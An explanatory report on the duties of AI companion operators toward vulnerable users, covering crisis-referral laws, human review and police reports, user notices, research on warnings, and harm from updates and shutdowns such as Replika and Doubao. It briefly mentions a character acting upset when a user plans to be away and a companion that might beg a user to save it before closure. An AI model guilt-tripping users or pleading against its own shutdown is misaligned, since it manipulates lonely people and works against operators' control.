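California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to stop it from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. Operators must publish the protocol on their websites and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

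New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, along with a referral to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also include crisis protocols.

An automatic message with a phone number can meet the referral duty in California and New York. Neither state requires anyone to read the conversation, call the user or check that the crisis line answered. California's annual count will record how many referrals a company made, so a company whose chatbot sends the number at every mention of sadness will have a high count. To judge the protocol, the state would also need to know how many people got through to a crisis line.

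Courts may require more than these laws do. In April 2026, the families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI, in part for failing to notify the police. Students, teachers and others who were there filed thirty more complaints in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the plaintiffs win, companies will have a strong reason to report more users. A company that has never looked at its users' conversations might also decide that it is safer not to start, which would be bad for people like Doreen.

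OpenAI already reports to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. According to Rijo, it made over 200 of these reports in the third quarter of 2026, or a little more than two a day, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish a regular Community Safety Report from 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), which would be most informative if it included how many of the police reports turned out to be justified.

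### What escalation costs the user

Human backup means that strangers may read what a user thought was private. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Users who learn of this are unlikely to distinguish it from a safety review. An operator should use different staff and records for the two kinds of review, and should let users refuse review for model improvement without losing safety review.

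Stored conversations can also reach the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Those numbers are small for a service of that size, but a reviewer's note that someone is suicidal would be especially damaging to disclose in, say, a custody dispute. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt conversations so that even the company cannot ordinarily read them. Automated systems would pass only critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small, vetted team. That would be a reasonable compromise if the automated systems are good, since no human could find a conversation they missed.

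People who fear that confiding will lead to a phone call may stop confiding. Take the earlier example of 500 crises a year, and suppose that without human backup everyone tells the companion and its reply leads 40% of them, or 200 people, to help. Suppose that human backup raises the rate to 60%. If everyone still confides, 300 people get help. But if a third of them stop confiding, only 333 confide and 200 get help, the same number as without backup. Those who stopped also lose the comfort of talking about their crisis.

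Nobody knows how many users would stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if they knew a person might read their conversations. An operator could find out by introducing human review for some new users before others, telling both groups plainly how it works, and comparing how often people in each group mention such thoughts. A lower rate among the reviewed users would be a reason to change the rules, though it would not prove that anyone had come to harm.

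A police visit is the outcome people fear most, and that fear keeps some of them from calling 988 at all, although its administrators say that fewer than 2% of calls involve the emergency services. A company that sent the police too readily would give its users more reason for that fear. If its reviewers sent officers to 20 people a day and were right about 80% of them, four people a day, or 1,460 a year, would get a visit they did not need. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

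A blanket refusal is hard to defend when someone has taken an overdose and stopped replying. Such a case justifies calling an ambulance, but whenever there is time, the gentler steps should come first: asking the user, ringing her, then contacting the person she named. The police may not come anyway. Since 2023, forces in England have been adopting the Right Care, Right Person policy, under which they decline many welfare checks unless there is an immediate risk of death or serious harm. Doreen's company should find out what her local force will do before it writes "call the police" into a procedure, and it should ask her now whether the neighbour can have a key.

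## Telling users what to expect and keeping other support open

Doreen can only decide whether the neighbour should have a key if she knows what her AI companion will do when she needs help. The company should explain this before she relies on the companion, and again a few months later, since reliance often grows gradually.

### A notice for the first day

Doreen needs to know that the companion will sometimes be down, that it can be wrong, who sees its alerts, what it can't do in an emergency, and what she should do then. For the app in the earlier examples, the notice might read:

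> The companion is a computer program. It will stop working for a few hours in most months, sometimes at night. It can be wrong, and it sounds just as sure when it is. Before you start, stop or mix medicines, ask a pharmacist or ring 111. The companion cannot call an ambulance. If you are hurt or in danger, ring 999. If you have not answered the morning greeting by noon, our staff will ring you. If they cannot reach you, they will ask your neighbour to knock. Nobody checks on you at other times. If you write about harming yourself, our staff may read that conversation and ring you. Keep your backup plan beside the phone.

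Every line has to be true of the service, so a company with no night staff can't copy the fifth paragraph unchanged. That paragraph may also discourage some people from confiding. But someone who finds out later that strangers read her messages has more reason to stop confiding, and may quit the app altogether.

A notice does not relieve the company of responsibility for wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

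### Whether warnings change what people do

In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) tested warnings of this kind from a robot. They showed 317 adults a video of the robot, followed by a story in which Chris, who has a knee injury, asks it for a Coke. In most versions of the story, the robot brings a Sprite instead. In about half of those, it has warned Chris that it might have trouble telling Coke from other drinks.

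The warning improved opinions of the robot. On a five-point scale, average trust after the mistake was 3.01 with the warning and 2.73 without it. But participants thought Chris would be about as willing to use the service again with the warning (2.97) as without it (2.94).

The researchers also varied what the robot did after the mistake:

| Robot's response | Chris's satisfaction | Willingness to use it again |
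|---|---:|---:|
| "OK" and nothing more | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| An apology | 2.46 | 3.06 |
| The wrong drink for free | 2.68 | 2.99 |
| A choice of what to do next | 2.36 | 3.12 |

When the robot made no mistake, both ratings were above 4.6, and none of these responses brought them close to that level. People who valued a friendly relationship with restaurant staff responded best to the apology, and those who cared more about efficiency preferred the free drink.

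All the participants imagined somebody else's minor disappointment, and Lee and colleagues did not select or compare people by how isolated or distressed they were. Chris could also see that the can was wrong, but Doreen can't see that an answer about a decongestant is wrong, so a warning has to make her check the answer, not just improve her opinion of the companion.

The usual warning on chatbots may not do that. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. After choosing a diagnosis, each student saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other one. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The students also had medical training and had already chosen a diagnosis,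 so they needed the warning less than Doreen would.

Warnings can also make people more cautious without making them better at judging advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that participants had to work out from hints. The 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Some became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it.

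Showing the model's confidence has similar problems. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. All participants used generative AI at least monthly. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had a high- or low-confidence indicator, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

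Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those shown low confidence. Right answers were also rated 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust, although trust fell more among those who had seen high confidence (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). But Doreen may never learn that an answer was wrong, so a misleading "high confidence" label could keep influencing her. An operator should not display a "high confidence" label unless it has checked how often answers with that label are right.

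More detail about an AI's uncertainty does not necessarily help users. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with a prepared AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step lowered people's confidence in their own answers and reduced the share of questions on which they searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

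Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They find more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail, which helped users detect errors in one study of three kinds of task. This is why the notice above mentions medicines. The evidence is limited, and none of the studies they reviewed compared warnings across different topics.

Even so, removing warnings may be a mistake. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell reports that these warnings have largely disappeared. The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn argues there that removing them makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the products more. That is plausible for the general public, even if the warning had no visible effect on medical students.

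None of these experiments specifically recruited people who were isolated or in distress, so the results can't show how a frightened person with nobody else to ask would respond to a warning.

### Apologising after a mistake

Suppose the company discovers that the companion gave Doreen bad advice about the decongestant. She will probably prefer an apology that explains the mistake to a bare "sorry". Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 online participants to choose between chatbot apologies in three invented conversations. Overall, the participants preferred explanations to expressions of sympathy, and liked bare apologies least. But they preferred sympathy when the chatbot had shown gender bias, and had no clear preference when it had invented a research paper.

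Explaining a chatbot's mistake can backfire. Of the people who rejected an explanation, about 12% saw it as making excuses or shifting blame. A chatbot may also make up a reason for its mistake, so the company should write the explanation.

Research on robots supports similar advice. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that an apology with an explanation is among the most effective ways to restore trust. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures mounted, and a broken promise did more damage than simpler responses. The companion should therefore never promise that a mistake won't happen again. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with repeated failures in which none of the usual responses restored trust to its original level.

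Most of this research treats restored trust as success. For Doreen, it could be dangerous. If the companion is no better at questions about medicines than it was last week, she should trust it less on that subject. The company's message should start with what she needs to do:

> On Monday the companion told you that you could take a decongestant with your blood pressure tablets. Some decongestants are not safe with them. Please do not take any more until you have spoken to your pharmacist. We are sorry. The companion still makes mistakes about medicines, so please check with the pharmacy next time as well.

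### A warning needs somewhere else to go

The strongest reason to doubt that warnings help people like Doreen is that a warning may worry them without giving them anything to do about it. Doreen can accept that the AI companion is sometimes wrong and still ask it, because everyone else she could ask is asleep.

Suppose the notice persuades Doreen to check three risky answers in ten instead of one. The share of mistakes that still get through is

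1 − (share of answers checked × share of checks that catch the mistake)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning leads a user to check 30% of a chatbot's answers instead of 10%. If she checks with a pharmacist who catches 80% of mistakes, the share that gets through falls from 92% to 76%. If she can only ask the chatbot again, which catches 10%, the share falls from 99% to 97%. The same warning stops eight times as many mistakes when she has someone competent to ask.

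The company should therefore help each user write a backup plan and print it, since a plan on the tablet is useless when the battery dies. Someone with few friends can fill most of it with services. Doreen's might look like this:

| If this happens | First | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| I am hurt or in danger | Ring 999 | Press my alarm pendant |
| I have fallen and can't reach the phone | Press my alarm pendant | Bang on the wall, keep warm, and wait for the noon check |
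| I have a question about my health or medicines | Ring the pharmacy: ______ | Ring 111 |
| I am frightened or very low | Ring Samaritans: 116 123 | Ring 111 and choose the mental health option |
| The companion has stopped working | Ring the company: ______ | Use this page until it is back |
| The home phone is dead | Use the mobile beside my bed | Go next door if it is safe |

Below the table, the page should have space for her address, her medicines, who has a key, who will notice if she goes quiet, and the date she will next check the numbers. The last two matter most to someone who lives alone. If she can't name anyone who will notice, the company should arrange a daily call or an alarm service before she starts to rely on the companion. An alarm pendant helps only if she wears it, including in the bathroom.

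There seem to be no trials of such a plan for people who depend on an AI system, but the company can at least test whether people understand the plan. It should include people without degrees, unlike Villavicencio and colleagues, who tested only graduates. Ayre, Taba and colleagues did better in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, which recruited 592 Australian adults without university education to test short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. But their main measure was what people intended to ask, which is a weak guide to what Doreen will do. The company should ask her to act it out: "It's the middle of the night, you have chest pain, and the screen is blank. Show me what you'd do."

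### Whether AI keeps people from each other

A backup plan covers emergencies, but many people would also like Doreen to have more company. Whether the companion should encourage this depends partly on how it already affects her contact with others.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, loneliness and human relationships did not differ overall between the groups over 21 days. Four weeks after the study, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

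This is decent evidence against a large effect within three weeks, but the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the drop in loneliness among ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks. An average can also hide opposite effects, if some people go out less and others gain confidence. In the Replika group, people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. The researchers did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, so this link may not be causal.

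Some systems help people practise for human contact. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with a chatbot called Noora and developed empathy skills that carried over into real life. But Noora's designers built it for practice, and a companion that agrees with everything may have the opposite effect. Cheong and colleagues argue that people who get used to a chatbot's endless patience may find it harder to tolerate awkward silences and other people's limits. This is a reasonable long-term worry, but they have not measured the effect.

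Users may also choose a chatbot over other people because it is more convenient. One user in the research by Namvarpour and colleagues liked that they could ask the chatbot "instead of waiting for permission, an appointment, or another person". Another reported that a character seemed upset when told the user would be away for a while. An operator should remove this reaction before adding any prompts about seeing friends, because it penalises users for doing what the prompts suggest.

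### Reminders that the companion is not human

New York and California already require chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. In *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), clinicians Frances and Noorily recommend that chatbots everywhere regularly tell users, "I'm not human." They also suggest that replacing people with AI may make it harder to return to human relationships.

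In University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argue that such reminders could do harm. Several studies have found that users become attached even when they know they are talking to software, whereas the rules assume they become attached because they forget. Some users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to increase closeness. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment, or make a lonely person feel even more alone.

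Other research partly supports the last point. Nguyen and colleagues found that confiding in an AI made some users more aware that they lacked similar support from people. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could lead someone to think of dying to join the companion. They cite a young person's final message expressing this wish, but the message does not show that a reminder played any part.

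Their paper is an opinion piece and does not establish how often reminders hurt people. They call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and they also want to identify the best wording (Michigan State University, 2026). They think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. An operator covered by the New York or California law still has to give the reminders it requires, but it can choose not to add more when a user is distressed.

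Both sides mostly discuss what the companion is, but Doreen has more need to know what it can do. If she writes at three in the morning that she has fallen, she needs to know whether help is coming. The reply "Nobody has seen this message, and I can't send help. Please ring 999 now" tells her, while "I'm not human" does not. The fuller reply may make her feel more alone, but without it she lies there waiting for somebody who isn't coming.

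### When there is nobody to suggest

"Have you thought about talking to a friend?" is a useful question for someone who has a friend, but to Doreen it may sound like a reminder that she has none. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of an MIT Media Lab study, reports a similar concern. The researchers want companions to act as bridges to other people, but they admit that this can be paternalistic when no accepting community is available. For example, a gay man does not need a chatbot to suggest that he turn to the family and church that have rejected him.

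Other support need not come from friends or relatives. A pharmacist can correct mistaken advice about medicines, and an alarm centre can notice if Doreen falls. For these kinds of help, the objection is mostly a reason for the system to suggest something specific that the operator has already checked. "Shall I put the pharmacy's number on the screen? It's open until six" is much more useful than general encouragement to seek support.

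The objection is much stronger for comfort and company. A Samaritans volunteer can help Doreen through one night but won't ring next week to ask about her hip. A befriending charity might, if it has a volunteer nearby. Suppose an operator offers an introduction to 1,000 users who have nobody else, 30% accept, and half of those are still in touch with their befriender after three months. Then 150 people have gained a second contact, which makes the introductions well worth offering, but the other 850 still have only the companion.

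The operator should keep the offer open to those 850 without repeating it every evening. If Doreen says she has nobody to ring, the companion should not suggest a friend again the next night. It could ask whether she would like help writing to her son. If she says no, it should keep talking to her, and the company should make sure the noon check and the phone numbers still work.

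## Changing or closing the service

The noon check and the phone numbers last only as long as the company keeps the app running, and Doreen may need them for longer. The company may replace the model, remove a feature, run out of money or have to obey a new law, and after any of these changes she could permanently lose the companion she knew.

Relational continuity, the user's ability to go on with the same companion in the same ways, can be lost even if the app remains available. Suppose an update gives Doreen a faster model that makes fewer mistakes, but its replies are brisk and it changes the subject when she talks about her husband. The company's monitoring would show the service working well, but Doreen would have lost most of what she used it for.

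### The Replika update

The best-studied change of this kind was made to the companion app Replika in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority had ordered its developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Some users wrote that they were in crisis, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide hotlines. Seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

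De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February of that year. Mentions of mental health problems rose fivefold after the update, from 4 of 3,072 posts (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%), but remained rare. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, the writer linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and in the other 40 to losing it.

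Some users felt very close to their companions, which helps explain these reactions. In a survey of 101 people from Replika forums, the average user felt closer to the companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a close relative. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses on a scale from 0 to 100. Losing Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Everyone surveyed was keen enough on Replika to join its online communities, so their answers are weak evidence of how casual users feel.

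Users can also feel a loss when an update improves their companion. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine one of three updates and rate how much they would mourn. Expected mourning was 13.9 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 21.4 if it became better at understanding language, and 40.0 if it could talk to thousands more people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last version was technically more capable. People are not always good at predicting their own grief, but the result suggests that a company that judges an update only by test scores could overlook the loss its users feel.

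Changes to general assistants can cause the same reaction. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company made the old model available again, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a newer study by De Freitas's team that compared the Replika and ChatGPT updates using 54,861 Reddit posts. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. The rise may have been smaller for ChatGPT because OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, or because Replika's users were more likely to have an intimate relationship with the software. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

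### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies 30 cases in which a company's change disrupted people's existing relationships with an AI companion. The cases occurred on 19 platforms from February 2023 to May 2026, and the paper sorts them into six types.

| Type of disruption | Events | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | The companion app Soulmate closed |
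| Limit on how much people can talk, or on what the app keeps | 7 | Chai limited some visible chat histories to 14 days |
| Limit on what people can talk about | 5 | ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to a different model |
| New underlying model | 4 | Character.AI users found characters repetitive after an update |
| Loss of one way to reach the service | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working, but its website did not |
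| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika dropped erotic role-play |

Safety or legal compliance was a reason for 15 of the changes, commercial trouble or strategy for 11, and product development for five. (One event had two reasons.)

The researchers also rated each event as high or low on four risk factors. In 22 of the 30 events, the change removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship. These included all five events that limited what people could talk about, even though those services stayed up. Nine events directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children. In 20 events, the company did not properly explain the change beforehand. In 22, it offered no transition support, such as data export, continued access to the old version, a refund or mental-health resources. An apology alone did not count as support.

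For 19 of the events, there was a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit to measure the reaction. The researchers took 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. Software labelled each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list measured grief. For each kind of expression, they fitted a model that works roughly like this:

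expected level on a given day = usual level + earlier trend + movement in control forums + jump at the disruption + (change in daily trend × days since the disruption)

The control forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They help separate the effect of a disruption from the effect of events that upset people everywhere, such as a week of frightening news.

Three kinds of distress rose sharply after an average disruption. The table shows the researchers' estimates, converted to percentage changes in the odds that a post expressed each kind.

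| Expression | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

The interval for suicidal thoughts includes zero, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of a quarter. Do and colleagues still report an increase because they used a different test, which allowed about 5% of all the effects they reported to have the wrong direction. A rise is likely but not certain, and it would be small in absolute terms. If 100 posts in 10,000 expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, about 111 would afterwards. Intensity of grief also rose, but there was no clear average jump in loneliness or depression.

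Differences between the events were larger. When a change broke relational continuity, the jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 45.6% larger than when it did not, and the jump for loneliness was 35.2% larger. (Oddly, the grief-related words in these forums were also more positive.)

Lack of transition support was associated with a 49.2% larger jump in loneliness. For example, if the odds of a lonely post stayed the same after a change with support, they would rise by about half after a similar change without it. The interval runs from 7% to 108%, so the true difference could be slight or very large. The difference also shrank by 3.8% a day, and at that rate it would be gone in about ten days.

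Poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. Depressive expression grew by an extra 1.4% a day after badly explained changes, but the interval for this estimate also includes zero.

The researchers found no clear difference for vulnerable groups either. This is weak evidence that such people cope as well as others, because few of the events involved them and the rating covered only groups that a company could identify beforehand, such as children or patients. If Doreen's general-purpose chatbot changed, the researchers would count her among ordinary users.

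As with the posts about outages, the data leave out people like Doreen who never post. A rise in distress on a forum can also mean that different people are posting. The software classified posts by words and short phrases, so it might have counted "they killed her", written about a companion, as a sign of something worse. Apart from complete losses of access to a companion, the researchers included only changes that had already drawn complaints, which probably makes disruptions look more upsetting than they usually are.

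The analysis is also poorly suited to measuring how much advance notice helps. It gives each event a single starting date, but people who hear about a closure a month ahead may be most upset on the day they hear. The rating for communication was also crude, since it counted the warning of about a week that Soulmate's users had as adequate.

The link between transition support and loneliness is a good reason to offer support, but it cannot show which kind helps, because companies that offer an export tool may also be more careful in other ways.

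### When the whole service closes

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 of its users open-ended questions in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Many decided what to do together with their companion, and most coped by saving its personality to recreate it on another platform. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few people were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught, and that many supported each other in online forums.

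Moxie was a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, closed after a funding round collapsed. *RIP Moxie*, a case study by Cagiltay and colleagues (2026) cited in Do and colleagues, found that the abrupt ending placed heavy emotional and technical burdens on families. Embodied announced the closure and introduced OpenMoxie so that the community could keep the robot's basic functions running. Parents could look after the children, but an older person who lives alone with such a robot would have to deal with both her own distress and the software.

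Do and colleagues describe only one experiment on advance warning, *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026) by Kim and colleagues. People felt less loss when they knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end than when it stopped suddenly, and the difference was greatest for the most attached people. This is better evidence for giving notice than the forum data, because the experiment compared the two kinds of ending directly. But losing an AI in an experiment matters much less than losing one you have confided in for two years.

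All these studies concern comfort and company. None measured what happens when the service that closes was also a person's only source of advice or the only system that would detect a fall.

### The Chinese withdrawals of 2026

New rules on human-like AI services took effect in China on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them jointly, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists requirements on content, safety assessments and measures against addiction, with extra protection for minors and older users. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss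 of Their AI Partners* reports that the rules also ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships".

That day, two of the country's biggest chatbots dropped their companion features. Alibaba's Qwen shut its feature down at once. ByteDance's Doubao gave people three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, and set 15 October as the date for permanent deletion. Doubao had more than 8 million such characters in May 2024. An AI-generated incident summary on the OECD's website, *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress*, says Tencent also dropped its companion features.

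The agencies had published the rules in April, so the companies had about three months to prepare. One user told Sixth Tone that Doubao's official notice arrived only in early July. She had worried about the rules since May but assumed that Doubao's characters would be spared.

Doubao offered more help than Qwen, but the move to Maoxiang disappointed users. Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers are not connected, and users doubted that the transferred characters would be the ones they knew. One woman gave up on Maoxiang because it showed advertisements and its AI broke character. A 24-year-old student, who had talked to a video-game character for more than five hours a day, tried to recreate him on other platforms, but each version fell short. Another user, who had few friends at school, had relied on her character for guidance late at night. She said her life gradually became boring without it.

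A journalist chose these few interviewees, so we cannot tell from their accounts how common such reactions were. The accounts do show that a transfer can succeed technically and still end the relationship.

The rules did not force every companion to close, since Maoxiang was still accepting characters. Losing a companion may even have helped some users. One woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a character she built from recordings of her former boyfriend, and she said this made her cling to the past. But the shutdown upset her so much that she paid another platform to build a replacement. A company that serves users in China should take legal advice on what it owes them when it withdraws a companion or a technical fault makes one unavailable.

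### When the company runs out of money

A company that runs out of money has little left to spend on closing its service gently. Six of the 11 withdrawals that Do and colleagues found, including Moxie's, happened for commercial or organisational reasons.

A sale to another company is probably better for attached users than closure, because their companions and conversations may survive. But the buyer may change the companions as soon as it owns them, so a sale can simply postpone the loss. A sale also gives users' most private conversations to a company they did not choose. Deleting everything would protect their privacy but would end every relationship on the platform. It would be fairer to ask each adult whether to transfer, export or delete their data, and to give them enough time to answer.

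### Whether people should be able to go back

In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update that made their companion cold towards them. Their expected mourning averaged 50.6 out of 100 if the change was final, and 39.0 if the company let them return to the old version. The option to return therefore helped, although expected mourning was still far higher than when nothing changed.

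For an update that changed nothing, the same option to reverse it raised expected mourning from 8.5 to 16.2. The researchers suggest that the option made people suspect a hidden difference. A company should therefore not advertise a way to reverse changes that nobody will notice.

For *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five forums for accounts of losing an AI companion, then read about 800 closely. People who believed they could undo the loss often kept trying to repair the companion, for example by loading old conversations into new models. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. The same was true of people who had ended the relationship themselves, though they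 may have been readier to leave.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The people in the experiment could return to the old version whenever they liked, while many of the forum users could not and were trying to recreate it from saved chats. It would be sensible to compromise by offering the old version for a fixed period and stating clearly when it will end. Nobody has tested this, and some people might spend the whole period dreading the end date.

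Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed their own endings. In their prototypes, the companion is a cloud, because people expect clouds to disappear. Once the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the companion suggests finishing. The app then reviews what the user has practised and holds a shared farewell. Knox and colleagues mention a gentler precedent in Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected ones died, but some well-kept ones found a partner and left.

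No one has tested the cloud prototypes on users, and they are risky for someone like Doreen. If she finally rang her son and the system counted the call as evidence that she no longer needed the companion, she would lose her main support because of one phone call. A planned ending suits a service that people join to practise social skills, but an operator should not impose one on a user who has nobody else.

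### A procedure for changes and closures

The steps below apply to both major updates and closures, though an update may not need all of them. Direct evidence supports only a few of the steps.

| Step | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Assess the change beforehand | Indirect: forum reactions were worse when a change broke relational continuity |
| Give notice | Fair: one experiment found less sense of loss |
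| Keep the old version for a time | Some: one experiment with an imagined change |
| Let users export their data | Indirect: it is one of several kinds of support that went with less loneliness |
| Hand users over to other support | None for AI companions |
| Watch for harm afterwards | None |
| Set money aside for closing down | None |

**Assessing the change.** The company should list what Doreen would lose in comfort, advice and noticing, and add these losses to its hazard log. The four risk factors used by Do and colleagues are a useful checklist because staff can rate them in advance. A planned change that breaks relational continuity and comes with no support should not go ahead in that form. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend a similar assessment that also considers whom users will blame and whether they will understand that the change is final.

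**Give notice.** No study has established how much notice is enough. For a companion that checks on older people, three months seems a reasonable minimum for closure, since it can take weeks to arrange an alarm and make sure that it works. The notice might read:

> The companion will close on 30 June. Until then it will work as usual. The morning check will stop on the same day, so we will ring you next week to help you arrange another one. You can keep a printed copy of your conversations. We are closing because we can no longer afford to run the service. It is not because of anything you did.

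The company itself should make the announcement, by post or phone as well as in the app. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest "sunset modes", in which the companion can acknowledge the coming change during a conversation. Doreen could then talk about the change and say goodbye, but staff must test that the companion does not beg her to save it or promise to return.

During an update, the company can keep the old model running alongside the new one and let people choose when to move. It has to keep testing the old model's replies to people in crisis for as long as anyone uses it. A company that rents its model also needs a contract that specifies how long the provider will keep that version available.

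Users should get a copy of their conversations, the companion's instructions and the facts it has stored about them, in a format that ordinary software can open. Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, gave people tools to export their conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers. Doreen would probably get more use from a printed book than from a file. Providers should warn anyone who wants to rebuild the companion elsewhere that the copy may feel different.

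**Handover to other support.** The new support has to be working before the old support stops. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 users fall each year and cannot reach a phone. If the morning check ended two weeks before a replacement began, about 12 people (300 × 14 ÷ 365) would have such a fall during the gap. The company should first transfer users who have nobody else, and staff should mark a user as transferred only after a test alert has reached the right person.

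Comfort is harder to replace. A befriending charity may have a waiting list, so the company should contact charities before it announces the closure.

After an update, the company can check for harm by comparing the number of crisis messages with earlier weeks and looking for people who have stopped writing. It should decide in advance what would make it reverse the change. After a closure there are no messages to count, so staff would have to phone users who had agreed to be called, perhaps after a week and again after a month. Loneliness is likely to be at its worst around the time of the first call, and the second could catch problems that developed slowly.

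**Set money aside.** Suppose that running the service for 10,000 people costs £60,000 a month and that an hour's help with the handover costs £20 per person. Three more months and the handover would then cost

(3 × £60,000) + (10,000 × £20) = £380,000

or £38 per user. A company that saved £1 per user each month would need just over three years to build this reserve, and many young companies fail sooner. Investors could provide the money at the start instead. Lawyers would also have to arrange the fund so that creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy.

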